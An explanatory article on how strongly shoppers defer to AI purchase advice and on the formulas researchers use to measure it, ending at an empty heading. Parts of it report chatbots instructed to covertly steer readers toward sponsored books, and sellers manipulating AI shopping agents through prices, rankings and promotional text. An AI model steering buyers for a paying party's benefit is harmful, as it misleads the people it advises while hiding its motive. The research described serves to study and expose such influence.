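# How much consumers defer to AI advice on purchases, and how it is measured

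## What counts as deferring to AI advice on a purchase?

Consumer deference to AI advice is the change that an AI system's recommendation causes in what a person buys. Shoppers have long taken advice from salespeople, friends, magazines and strangers' reviews. They can now also describe what they need in ordinary language to a program such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, and get back a named product with reasons for choosing it. Researchers in marketing, psychology and human-computer interaction study how much these recommendations change what people buy, and whether buyers are better off as a result.

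A shopper who is leaning towards a $90 pair of headphones asks an AI assistant for advice, and it recommends a $140 pair, which she buys. Whether she deferred depends on what she would have bought without the advice. She deferred if she would have bought the $90 pair, because the advice changed her choice. But if she was about to switch anyway, perhaps because a friend had praised the $140 pair, she merely agreed with the assistant.

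Deference is hard to observe because nobody can watch the same person shop both with and without the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions, warn that counting how often people's answers match the AI's does not show how the advice influenced them. Researchers therefore ask people to choose before and after seeing the advice, or compare advised shoppers with similar people who got no advice. Several formulas turn these comparisons into a number.

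### Trust, use and persuasion

Researchers who study automation treat trust as an attitude that people feel or express toward an adviser, and use "reliance" to mean acting on the advice. Deference is the part of reliance that the advice itself causes.

People sometimes rely on an assistant they don't trust much. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants rated an assistant that the experimenters labelled "Unhelpful" at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Similarly, Nora may say she distrusts chatbots and still buy the recommended headphones, because she knows nothing about headphones and has no better adviser. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system they don't trust highly. Nora may also think the assistant is excellent without relying on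 it, if she listens to its full argument and then buys the $90 pair because she likes the colour.

A person can be willing to use an AI adviser and still be suspicious of it. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (2026) reports a small usability test of a chatbot that advises on products. Six of the seven participants said they would use or try such an adviser, four of them because it saves effort or time. Two of the seven raised the possibility that a commercial version would push them towards more expensive products, so at least one person was willing to use or try the adviser despite this suspicion. One of the two also planned to check its answers against another source the first few times. Seven people are too few to estimate how common this is.

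Using an AI adviser means consulting it, and people consult for many reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people three chatbots that responded to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion that would leave less time with one's children. The researchers built the chatbots around each participant's values, which they had measured beforehand. One chatbot recommended the option those values favoured, for reasons the participant shared. Another recommended the same option for reasons alien to the participant. The third argued from the participant's own values for the opposite option, and participants picked it most often as the one to ask, in 40% of selections. Some of them seem to have wanted to hear the best case against their own leaning. A shopper who consults an assistant for that reason has used it but may not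 change their mind.

Conversation records also preserve what a user typed after getting advice, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they leave the user's private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved. If Nora types "thanks, that helps" and closes the window, the record doesn't show whether she bought anything. Finding out requires data on what the same people did afterwards. *Straight to the Product* (2026) draws such data from a consumer panel that records both its members' chats and the web pages they visit.

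Persuasion is an adviser's attempt to move a buyer towards an option through its choice of words and arguments, and it may not succeed. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) separated persuasion from mere use in experiments where frequent e-book readers each picked a book to receive. The researchers marked a fifth of the products at random as sponsored. Some readers talked to a chatbot that placed sponsored books first and described them neutrally, while others talked to one instructed to persuade them to choose a sponsored book. The instructions to persuade more than doubled the share of readers who chose a sponsored book.

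Persuasion can help a buyer, as when an assistant talks Nora out of headphones that will not connect to her phone. The harmful kind is called steering, which means promoting an option for a reason other than the buyer's interest, such as a payment from the seller. Buyers have some defence against steering in what marketing scholars call "persuasion knowledge", their beliefs about attempts to influence them. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites earlier research in which consumers scrutinised a recommendation more closely when its commercial motive was easy to see. Nora knows that the man in the electronics shop wants a sale, but she may have no clear idea of what a chatbot's maker wants.

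### Lists, chatbots and agents

AI advice on purchases reaches people through three kinds of adviser, and Nora could meet all of them in one afternoon.

A recommendation list is a ranked selection of products on a shop's website. Software often compiles it from records of what earlier customers bought. Other lists start from the shopper's stated requirements. If Nora ticks "wireless" and "under $150", the software matches those requirements to the properties of each product. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) calls this constraint-based recommendation. A list influences her through the order of the products and what it leaves out, rather than through argument, since few people buy products that appear far down the list.

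A chatbot can adapt its arguments to the shopper. If Nora says that headphones hurt her ears after an hour, the next answer takes that into account, explains why one pair is lighter, and plays down the price. Salvi and colleagues see this as a new opening for commercial influence. On a search page, a shopper can scroll past the sponsored results or learn to recognise them. In a conversation, the same model answers the question and chooses which products to highlight and how to describe them, so nothing visibly separates the advertising from the answer. Like the chatbot's maker, sellers have an interest in the answer. They can practise what marketers call generative engine optimisation, which *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) classes with adversarial attacks that aim to influence a model's responses.

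A buying agent goes further and carries out all or most of the purchase. By November 2026 several large companies offered tools like this. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) names Meta's Muse, which searches for products and prepares purchases for the user's approval, and OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which lets eligible users pay through an AI agent. Muse blurs the line between chatbot and agent because it fills the basket but leaves the user to approve the purchase.

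With a list or a chatbot, Nora sees the advice and then decides. With an agent, she makes her main decision earlier, when she hands over the job, and afterwards she can only object. Her deference is still judged against what she would have bought on her own, and there is reason to doubt that an agent would choose the same thing. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of sellers' influence on AI shoppers, cites a benchmark that tested how well language models predicted users' next actions in 31,865 real online shopping sessions. The best model working from a prompt alone was right 11.86% of the time, and such models tended to make more purchases than the real users had. The audit also cites an experiment, ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short promotional texts caused large, predictable shifts in what AI agents chose. A person who delegates to an agent is therefore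 affected by whatever influenced the agent, without having seen it.

People appear more reluctant to let AI act for them than to ask it for advice. When Park and colleagues had participants imagine new tasks for the three chatbots, they chose "none of them" 12% of the time for consultation and 38% of the time when the chatbot would act on their behalf. None of these hypothetical tasks was a purchase, but a shopping survey found a similar pattern. According to Money Talks News' *Is AI This Holiday Shopping Season's Secret Santa?* (2026), 65% of shoppers were willing to get gift ideas from AI, but only 23% would trust it to pay for them.

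### Why a purchase is harder to study than a forecast

Suppose an experimenter asks someone to guess tomorrow's temperature, shows her a computer's forecast, and lets her revise the guess. Once the actual temperature is known, the experimenter can tell whether she should have changed her guess, and by how much.

The field's standard terms are defined for questions that have a correct answer. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct AI advice. They screened 729 search results and found 22 studies that measured, by objective standards, whether people relied on AI appropriately. Such standards require a correct answer, and a choice between two novels has none, because one reader may want a slow family saga and another a thriller.

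Over-reliance and under-reliance need looser definitions for purchases. Over-reliance is following advice that serves the buyer's purposes worse than their own judgement would, and under-reliance is ignoring advice that would serve those purposes better. These definitions can be applied only to the extent that somebody can rank the options for that particular buyer.

The quality of advice on headphones can partly be checked, for example by whether a pair connects to the buyer's phone and costs less than their limit. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* judges product choices by whether the evidence shows that a product meets the explicit constraints in a request. Other tests of AI advice that it surveys use the preferences of an online community or a marking scheme written by experts. A community favourite can still hurt the buyer's ears, so agreement with the community is weaker evidence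 of good advice than a met requirement. The clearest cases of a bad choice are dominated options, which leave the buyer worse off than an available alternative whatever happens and whatever their taste. An example is paying $20 more for the same headphones with the same warranty and delivery.

Outside these cases, researchers need a proxy for quality. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in place of the book they had just picked, reasoning that anyone who kept the book valued it at more than a dollar. This is a sensible test of whether people like the book they ended up with, but it cannot show whether they would have liked a different one more, because they never received one.

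A measure of deference shows how much advice influenced a buyer, but not whether it helped her. Nora leaned towards the $90 headphones, then bought the pair the AI recommended, which cost $50 more. If the two pairs are about equally good, following the recommendation saved her an evening of comparing reviews. If the $90 pair would have broken within months, the advice improved her choice. If a manufacturer paid for the recommendation, the extra $50 may have bought her nothing. She deferred by the same amount in all three cases, and an observer who knows only which pair she leaned towards and which she bought can't tell them apart.

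### How many people shop with AI

Surveys from the autumn of 2026 agree that AI shopping advice is common in the United States, but their estimates differ. Zeller (2026), writing for the National Retail Federation, the American retailers' trade association, reported in *Half of holiday shoppers plan to use AI this season* that 49% of holiday shoppers planned to use AI for their winter holiday shopping. The figure was 68% in Generation Z, 63% among millennials, 47% in Generation X and 23% among baby boomers. *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (94.5 WPTI, 2026) reports that in October YouGov put the share at 34% of likely holiday shoppers, more than double its 2025 figure. By contrast, Sataua reports that 72% of Americans in Bank of America's survey did not plan to use AI tools for holiday shopping, up from 49% a year earlier.

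The surveys asked different groups, and their questions may have differed too, which could account for much of the gap between 49% and the 28% or less implied by Bank of America's survey. The opposite trends are harder to explain, because Bank of America says it worded its question identically in both years. One of its executives suggested that some of the previous year's curiosity had worn off. Holiday gift buying is also unrepresentative of shopping in general. Among the bank's respondents who did not plan to use AI, 37% said that it takes away the personal aspect of giving, an objection that hardly applies to things people buy for themselves.

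All these numbers describe plans, and Bank of America has no data on whether shoppers are using AI less. They also combine very different kinds of use. Zeller found that 39% of Generation Z AI users and 43% of millennial AI users described AI as a shopping assistant at every step, while a third of baby boomers who use it wanted only quick answers. In the Bank of America survey, the most common planned use of AI was comparing prices or deals, at 17%. A person who has already chosen her headphones and asks where they are cheapest is using AI but not taking its advice on what to buy.

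Intending to use a tool is also not the same as trusting it. Zeller calls AI "a trusted tool" based on the 49%, but in YouGov's survey 56% of AI shoppers worried about inaccurate or outdated information.

PYMNTS's *Black Friday's Biggest Spenders Let AI Lead the Way* (2026) found that heavy AI shoppers expected to spend 46% more than average, but this doesn't show that AI advice caused the extra spending. These shoppers could just as easily have had longer shopping lists. Parents with many presents to buy and little time, a group that Zeller singles out as natural users of an assistant, would spend more than average with or without one. To measure the effect of the advice, researchers would have to compare these shoppers with others who had equally long lists and no assistant.

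## How is deference measured?

Psychologists who study advice mostly use the judge-advisor experiment, in which a participant, the "judge", makes an estimate, sees the estimate of an adviser (a person or a program), and then gives a final answer. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace the design to a 1995 paper by Sniezek and Buckley. AI researchers have adopted it too. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed collected people's decisions in sequence.

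### Weight of advice

The judge-advisor experiment yields three numbers, and the weight of advice combines them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose Karl plans to spend 200 euros on a coffee machine. A chatbot recommends a budget of 300 euros, and he settles on 240. He has moved 40 of the 100 euros between his plan and the advice, so the weight is 0.4. It would be 0 if he had stuck to 200 and 1 if he had gone to 300.

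The formula fails when the adviser agrees with Karl. If the chatbot had also recommended 200 euros, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people to estimate the size of crowds in photographs and dropped all such cases, which is the recommended practice. But agreement can affect a buyer too. Karl may feel surer of his 200 euros and stop looking at cheaper machines. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* therefore introduces a measure that uses the probabilities people assign to all possible answers, as well as their best guess. It can detect a change in confidence even when the best guess stays the same.

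Advice close to the first estimate causes a different problem. If Karl first estimates 200 euros, the chatbot recommends 205 and he goes to 210, his weight is 2, although he moved by only ten euros. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles this in two ways. One is to average only the rounds in which the advice was at least five units from the first estimate. The other is to find the single weight that best fits all the rounds, which amounts to averaging the weights and counting each in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the first estimate. Say Karl's weight was 0.4 for the coffee machine, where the gap was 100 euros, and 1 for a grinder, where it was 10 euros. The plain average is 0.7. The pooled weight is (0.4 × 10,000 + 1 × 100) / 10,100, or about 0.41, because the coffee machine counts a hundred times as much as the grinder. Two studies of equally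 deferential people could easily report different numbers just because they average differently.

People also overshoot the advice or move away from it, which puts the weight outside the range from 0 to 1. Logg and colleagues set anything above 1 to 1 and anything below 0 to 0. The formula that Bogert and colleagues print takes absolute values, so it ignores the direction in which a person moved, and they exclude weights above 2. The choice makes a difference for Karl, who planned to spend 200 euros and got the advice to spend 300:

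| Karl's final budget (euros) | Plain formula | Cut off at 0 and 1 | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 240 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 320 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |

If the chatbot annoys Karl so much that he cuts his budget to 160 euros, the cut-off gives him the same score as someone who ignored the advice, while taking absolute values gives him the same score as someone who followed it 40% of the way. This hardly matters when people estimate crowd sizes, because few people are annoyed by an estimate, but a pushy sales recommendation is more likely to put people off.

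Different behaviour can produce the same average weight. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, reanalysed three sets of advice experiments and found that individual weights cluster at 0, at 1 and somewhere in between. An average of 0.4 may therefore come from ten shoppers who each moved 40% of the way to the advice, or from six who ignored it and four who adopted it fully. A shop that stocks a 300-euro machine would sell none in the first case and four in the second. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, cite four experiments in which people picked either their own estimate or the adviser's close to half the time.

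Himmelstein and Budescu replace the average with a two-step model. A person first decides whether to decline the advice, adopt it or compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move. This separates influences that an average combines. In an experiment where people estimated distances between European capitals, for example, they gave little weight to advice close to their own estimate, mainly because they declined it. Researchers sometimes lose such information when they clean their data. Bogert and colleagues removed 14 people from their first experiment for always adopting the advice exactly or always ignoring it, although these were their clearest cases of complete deference and complete resistance.

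### Switching, and the share who choose a promoted product

Most purchases are choices between products, and there is no halfway point between two pairs of headphones. Researchers can still ask twice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for instance, participants read a personal finance scenario, pick one of four or five options, see an AI's response and then submit a final choice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) summarises data of this kind with two fractions:

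agreement fraction = final choices that match the advice / all choices

switch fraction = switches to the advised option / cases in which the first choice differed from the advice

Suppose 100 shoppers choose between two coffee machines, and 50 of them pick the one the chatbot is about to recommend. Of the other 50, 10 switch to it after the advice. The agreement fraction is 60% (60 of 100), and the switch fraction is 20% (10 of 50). The agreement fraction alone would greatly overstate the chatbot's influence, because 50 of the 60 shoppers who agreed had chosen that machine before the advice.

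*Algorithm, Expert, or Both* (2024) showed participants advice only when it contradicted their first choice, since advice that matches cannot reveal deference. In a pre-study with ten students, nobody had changed their mind after matching advice. However, participants learned that any advice they received would contradict their choice, whereas a real shopping assistant responds whether or not its advice matches the shopper's choice.

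The switch fraction also includes people who would have changed their minds anyway. If 4 of the 50 would have switched without the advice, the advice changed the choices of only 6, or 12%. Estimating how many would have switched anyway requires a control group that chooses twice with no advice in between. When there are more than two products, the fraction leaves out people whom the advice leads to choose a product it didn't recommend, such as a shopper who reads the case for machine B, reconsiders and buys machine C.

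Asking for a first choice is artificial, and people may stick to a choice because they have just declared it. Researchers can instead let each person choose once and compare groups. Salvi and colleagues did this in their e-book experiments, measuring the sponsored share, which is the percentage of participants who pick a product that the experimenters marked for promotion. This share was 61.2% among participants whose chatbot had instructions to persuade them.

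That number means little without a baseline. One baseline is chance. One book in five was sponsored, so people picking blindly would choose a sponsored one 20% of the time. The other is a control group of readers who used an ordinary search engine that listed sponsored books first, and 22.4% of them chose a sponsored book. The control group is the better baseline because real people don't pick blindly. Compared with that group, the chatbot raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 38.8 percentage points.

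Chance is a usable baseline only because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, which made them no better on average than the rest. A real seller would probably promote products that already sell well, and half its customers might buy those without any advice. Group comparisons also measure only the net change in purchases. If a chatbot persuades ten shoppers to buy the promoted product and puts off four who were about to buy it, the number of buyers rises by only six.

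### The persuasion rate

A rise from 20% to 30% and a rise from 85% to 95% are both 10 points. In the second case, though, only 15 people in 100 were left to convince, and the message convinced 10 of them. The persuasion rate corrects for this by dividing by the share who would not have chosen the option anyway:

persuasion rate = (treated share − control share) / (1 − control share)

For the e-books this is (61.2 − 22.4) / (100 − 22.4) = 38.8 / 77.6, or 50%. Of the readers who would not otherwise have taken a sponsored book, the chatbot won over half. (Salvi and colleagues use the term "Persuasion Rate" for the plain 61.2%, so readers have to check which of the two a paper means.)

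DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, used the persuasion rate to compare campaigns aimed at consumers, voters, donors and investors. In one of their examples, the choice of measure changes which customers seem to have responded more. A women's clothing retailer sent randomly chosen customers 17 catalogues over eight months instead of 12. The number of purchases rose by 5% among customers who had bought often in the past and by 14% among those who had bought less often. But the persuasion rate, which is based on whether a customer buys anything at all, was 7.0% for the frequent buyers and 4.3% for the others.

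The short formula assumes that everyone in the treated group received the message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give a longer formula for cases where only some did. It first divides the effect by the difference in exposure between the two groups. In their illustration, a mailing raises voter turnout by one percentage point. Only 10% of the treated group received it, and 80% would have voted regardless, so the persuasion rate is 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%.

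A shop that adds an assistant is in a similar position, since many customers never open it. But Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, point out that the longer formula does not in general estimate the persuasion rate of any actual population, and that its usual approximate form can exceed 100%. In an exaggerated example, one customer in five uses the assistant when the shop offers it. None of these customers would otherwise have bought the promoted kettle, and half of them buy it after the chat. All the other customers buy it anyway. Sales rise from 80% of customers to 90%, and the longer formula gives (0.10 / 0.20) / 0.20, or 250%, when the true rate is 50%.

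The error arises because dividing by exposure gives a result for the people who used the assistant, but the share left to convince is measured among all customers, a different group. The short formula gives the right answer in this example. More generally, Jun and Lee prove that when some people miss the message, the short formula gives a lower bound on the true rate if the researchers assigned access at random.

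That result, and the 50% for the e-books, also assume that nobody moves against the advice, so every reader who would have chosen a sponsored book unprompted still chooses one after talking to the chatbot. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, list distrust, annoyance and a feeling of coercion as reasons why this might fail, and work out what can still be estimated if it does. The data then give only a range, which for the e-books runs from 50% to 79%. The upper figure is the share of chatbot users who chose a sponsored book divided by the share of readers who would not have chosen one unprompted (61.2 / 77.6). It describes the extreme case in which the chatbot put off every reader who would have picked a sponsored book, and the whole 61.2% came from the others. Any backlash therefore means that the chatbot won over more people than the simple formula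 implies.

Many shop visitors buy nothing, which also complicates the persuasion rate. Jun and Lee define a version of the rate that covers only people who would otherwise have bought a rival product. Suppose that without advice, 10 of 100 visitors would buy the promoted kettle, 30 a rival kettle and 60 nothing. If the advice wins over 6 of the 30 rival buyers and no one else, the ordinary persuasion rate is 6 / 90, or about 7%. Among those who would have bought a rival kettle, it is 6 / 30, or 20%. The second rate is more useful to a seller trying to win customers from rivals.

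### Measures in money

Counting switches treats a shopper who moves from $90 headphones to a $95 pair the same as one who moves to a $400 pair. Measures in money reflect the size of the change.

The most direct measure is spending. Researchers give each participant a real budget, say $50, let them keep whatever they don't spend, and compare average spending between people who get advice and people who don't. If the advised group spends an average of $27 and the other group $24, the advice raised spending by $3 per person. But the same average could come from one person in ten spending $30 more and the rest spending the same. People may also spend an experimenter's money more freely than their own.

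Willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person would still buy. People asked for it directly tend to understate it, as they would when haggling. The standard remedy is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which the participant names her highest price and a price is then drawn at random. If the drawn price is at or below hers, she buys at the drawn price, and otherwise she keeps her money. Her answer affects whether she buys but not the price she pays, so she gains nothing by understating it. If Nora would pay up to $95 for the recommended headphones before the advice and up to $120 after it, the advice raised her willingness to pay by $25, even if the shop charges $140 and she never buys them. The procedure works only for participants who understand it, and some will still bid as if they were haggling.

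The third option is to offer cash in place of the chosen product, as Salvi and colleagues did. They chose the amount using a pilot, in which almost everyone took the cash at $2, leaving little room for differences between groups, while about 35% kept the book at $1. In the main experiments, between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuaded readers had come to want their books as much as anyone else did.

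Readers may have been easy to steer because many evidently did not care much which book they had picked. In every group, more than 60% preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40. A single one-dollar offer also shows only whether a reader values her book at more than a dollar, so someone who values it at $1.50 and someone who values it at $7 give the same result.

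### Was it right to follow the advice?

To judge whether people moved too far or not far enough, researchers need a benchmark. For numerical estimates there is a mathematical one. Bednarik and Schultze assume that the judge and the adviser make independent estimates, each correct on average but with some spread around the truth. Their error variance, the average of the squared misses, measures that spread. The most accurate final answer then gives the advice this weight:

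weight the advice deserves = judge's error variance / (judge's error variance + adviser's error variance)

If the judge's error variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1, the advice should get a weight of 0.75. If the two variances are equal, it should get 0.5. In the first example, following the formula gives the final answer an error variance of 0.75, which is lower than either the judge's or the adviser's alone. But the judge has to know how accurate she is. If she wrongly thinks she is as accurate as the adviser and averages the two answers, the error variance is 1, the same as if she had copied the adviser's answer.

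Researchers often treat 0.5 as the proper weight, but *Context of advice* argues that this holds only when the advice is exactly as reliable as one's own estimate. In one experiment it cites, the advice came from a random number generator, so the proper weight was 0. The proper weight can also be close to 1. Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm based on the estimates of 314 people. If those people were as accurate as the judge and made independent errors, the formula gives a weight of 314/315, but participants gave the algorithm 0.34. Other participants, whose advice came from one randomly chosen person, gave it 0.24, when the proper weight under the same assumptions was 0.5. Participants therefore gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell much further short of the proper weight.

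Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people give more weight to advice when the adviser is described as better. They moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The risk is that people give too much weight to poor advice from an adviser with an impressive description.

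This calculation applies to the factual questions within a purchase, such as how long a battery will last or what a repair will cost. It does not apply to Karl's budget, because there is no true amount that he ought to spend. It also assumes that the adviser is right on average, and a seller's assistant may not be. Suppose the adviser in the example above is consistently off by 2 units, in a direction the judge doesn't know. The square of that error, 4, is added to the adviser's variance in the denominator, so the deserved weight halves from 0.75 to 3 / (3 + 1 + 4), or about 0.38, even though the adviser's estimates still vary less than the judge's.

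For choices between options, the simplest approach is to count how often people follow correct advice and how often they ignore incorrect advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on explanations in AI-assisted decisions, points out that such counts, like the agreement fraction, include people who held the AI's answer all along. The remedy is a pair of measures that count only the cases where the first answer and the advice conflict:

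relative AI reliance = switches to the advice / cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = first answers kept / cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can also be measured for purchases, with "better" and "worse" advice in place of "right" and "wrong". For example, if the advice was better than a shopper's first choice in 40 cases and she accepted it in 28, her relative AI reliance is 70%. If it was worse in another 20 cases and she rejected it in 8, her relative self-reliance is 40%. Someone who always followed the advice would score 100% and 0%, and someone who always ignored it would score 0% and 100%, so a high score on one measure alone doesn't show that a shopper can tell good advice from bad. The study that proposed the two measures found that explanations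 affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance, a difference that a single score would have obscured.

*Knowing About Knowing* also measures the accuracy of final answers across all the cases of disagreement, which in the example is 36 out of 60, or 60%. Unlike the pair, this figure depends on how often the advice is better. If the advice had been better in only 20 cases and worse in 40, the same shopper with the same habits would have got 14 + 16 = 30 right, or 50%. But the pair discards every case without a conflict, which can leave very few to count.

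Even when a choice has no correct answer, researchers can include dominated options, which are worse than an alternative in some way and better in none. If two index funds track the same index and differ only in fees, the more expensive one is close to a dominated option, so such pairs are useful for testing advice. But real advice is seldom so plainly good or bad. A shopper who avoids the fund with the higher fee may still follow a biased recommendation between two decent pairs of headphones.

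Researchers can also ask people what they want before the advice arrives and score the options accordingly. Suppose Nora says comfort matters twice as much to her as sound. The $90 headphones get 8 for comfort and 6 for sound, for a total of 22 points, and the $140 pair gets 6 and 9, for a total of 21. On this benchmark, advice to buy the $140 pair is slightly worse than her own choice of the $90 pair. But a one-point gap could disappear if she answered the same questions again the next day. Good advice may also change what she wants, for instance by pointing out that she will mostly wear the headphones on trains, where blocking out noise matters more than comfort or sound. If she then followed the advice, researchers using her earlier preferences would wrongly classify her as over-reliant.

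### Threats to validity

With any of these measures, people may choose differently when nothing depends on the choice. In tasks with a correct answer, researchers can pay for accuracy: Logg and colleagues entered accurate participants into a raffle for $10, and Bogert and colleagues paid the most accurate fifth an extra 50 cents. Taste has no correct answer, so researchers have to deliver the product to make a choice between products matter. Salvi and colleagues promised to deliver a book. Logistical problems forced them to pay out its price instead, but they learned this only after collecting the data, so participants chose believing they would receive the book. Participants still weren't spending their own money, and Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out the weighing of costs in real purchases.

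Participants may also guess the purpose of an experiment and act as they think the experimenter wants. The judge-advisor design makes the purpose easy to guess, because participants answer, see advice and then answer again. Instructions can add to the pressure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* told its control group that the AI's way of advising had been shown to "produce better downstream decisions". That cover story is reasonable for comparing two kinds of adviser, but it makes the absolute level of deference hard to interpret. Salvi and colleagues avoided the problem by concealing the promotion from most participants until the end. However, they recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and some of them may have been wary.

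Most of these experiments also last one session, and the e-book study took a median of about 11 minutes. Someone who uses the same assistant for a year finds out whether its recommendations are good. Salvi and colleagues say that repeated use could strengthen persuasion as trust builds or weaken it as people grow sceptical, and researchers can't tell which from a single session.

Asking people whether advice influenced them is a poor way to measure its influence. Only 22.3% of the readers whose chatbot was trying to persuade them reported noticing any bias, although their choices differed from the control group's by 38.8 points. Surveys that ask shoppers how much AI affected their purchases share this weakness. Product follow-through is the share of assistant answers naming a product that are followed by a visit to the product's page within a day. It relies on browsing records instead of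 memory, but without a comparison group it also counts shoppers who would have visited the page anyway.

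## Do people weigh advice differently when it comes from an algorithm instead of a person?

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people give advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm instead of a person, and algorithm appreciation when they give it more. Both terms are relative, so if Nora moves 30% of the way towards a salesman's suggestion and 20% of the way towards the same suggestion from a chatbot, she shows algorithm aversion even though the chatbot also influenced her.

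### Abandoning an algorithm after it errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence of aversion to algorithms. It suggests that a driver who picks a slow route herself will shrug it off, but might stop using her satnav if it had sent her that way.

In their first study, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. They read past applicants' records, including test scores and work experience, and forecast how well each applicant had done on the course. The researchers had built a statistical model that made forecasts from the same information. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group practised on 15 applicants and saw how far off their own forecasts were, another saw the model's forecasts and errors, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. Finally, everyone chose whether to be paid for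 their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, at a dollar for each forecast that came close enough.

Relying on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for relying on their own forecasts. But people who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than people who had not.

Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies. In some, participants ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers, a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In another, participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Each time, people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to bet on it. People who saw both the model's and the human's forecasts were among the least likely to bet on the model, although 83% of them saw it outperform the human. Counting only those who saw the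 model outperform the human, the drop is statistically significant in three of the four studies that varied what people saw.

Confidence ratings help explain the result. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors lowered people's confidence in themselves from 2.70 to 2.47, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants also overestimated the model. In the largest airline study, those who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6 right.

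This suggests that shoppers could lose more trust in an AI assistant than in a salesman after a few obvious mistakes. But shoppers seldom see mistakes as clearly as these participants did. If Nora buys the $140 headphones, she never finds out whether she would have been happier with the $90 pair. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see its errors.

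### The same advice under two labels

The people in those studies were choosing between forecasters of different quality. Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source. The advice was an average of other people's estimates, so they could truthfully attribute it to people or to an algorithm. In three judge-advisor experiments, participants gave it more weight under the algorithm label:

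| What participants estimated | Participants | Weight when "from people" | Weight when "from an algorithm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| A song's place in the coming week's chart | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How one stranger would rate another as a date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The result surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues showed the dating materials to 119 researchers, most of them reached through a judgement and decision making mailing list, and offered a prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give human advice a weight 0.14 higher than algorithmic advice.

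Participants in these experiments saw only one adviser, so Logg and colleagues also let 52 people choose an algorithm or another participant as their adviser. Thirty-nine (75%) chose the algorithm, which was sensible because the other participant was a stranger with no known skill at guessing weights.

People's preference for the model weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from the 2015 paper, without showing anyone the model's record. They found that 88% of people tied their bonus to the model when the alternative was a stranger's estimate, but only 66% did when it was their own. Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups, so the difference came from people rating their own estimates above a stranger's.

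Logg and colleagues compared 301 ordinary participants with 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts at work more often. Both groups guessed a weight and forecast three events, such as whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The ordinary participants relied more on algorithmic advice than on human advice, while the professionals relied little on either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the ordinary participants' when the advice came from an algorithm. The two groups differed in more than expertise (67 of the 70 professionals were men), so this is weak evidence about how knowledgeable shoppers use AI advice.

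People also lean on algorithms more when a question is hard. Bogert and colleagues tested this in three crowd-counting experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance. About 1,500 participants saw advice attributed either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.036 on hard ones. In the second, where each participant saw both kinds of advice, the label made a reliable difference only on hard photographs. If this holds for shopping, the label would matter more for a laptop than for a doormat. However, Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found no effect of difficulty, or the opposite effect.

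In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. People weighted this bad advice 0.11 lower than good advice when it came from the crowd, and more than 0.14 lower when it came from the algorithm. As in the 2015 result, people punished an algorithm more than they punished other people for the same error.

### Why the two results are compatible

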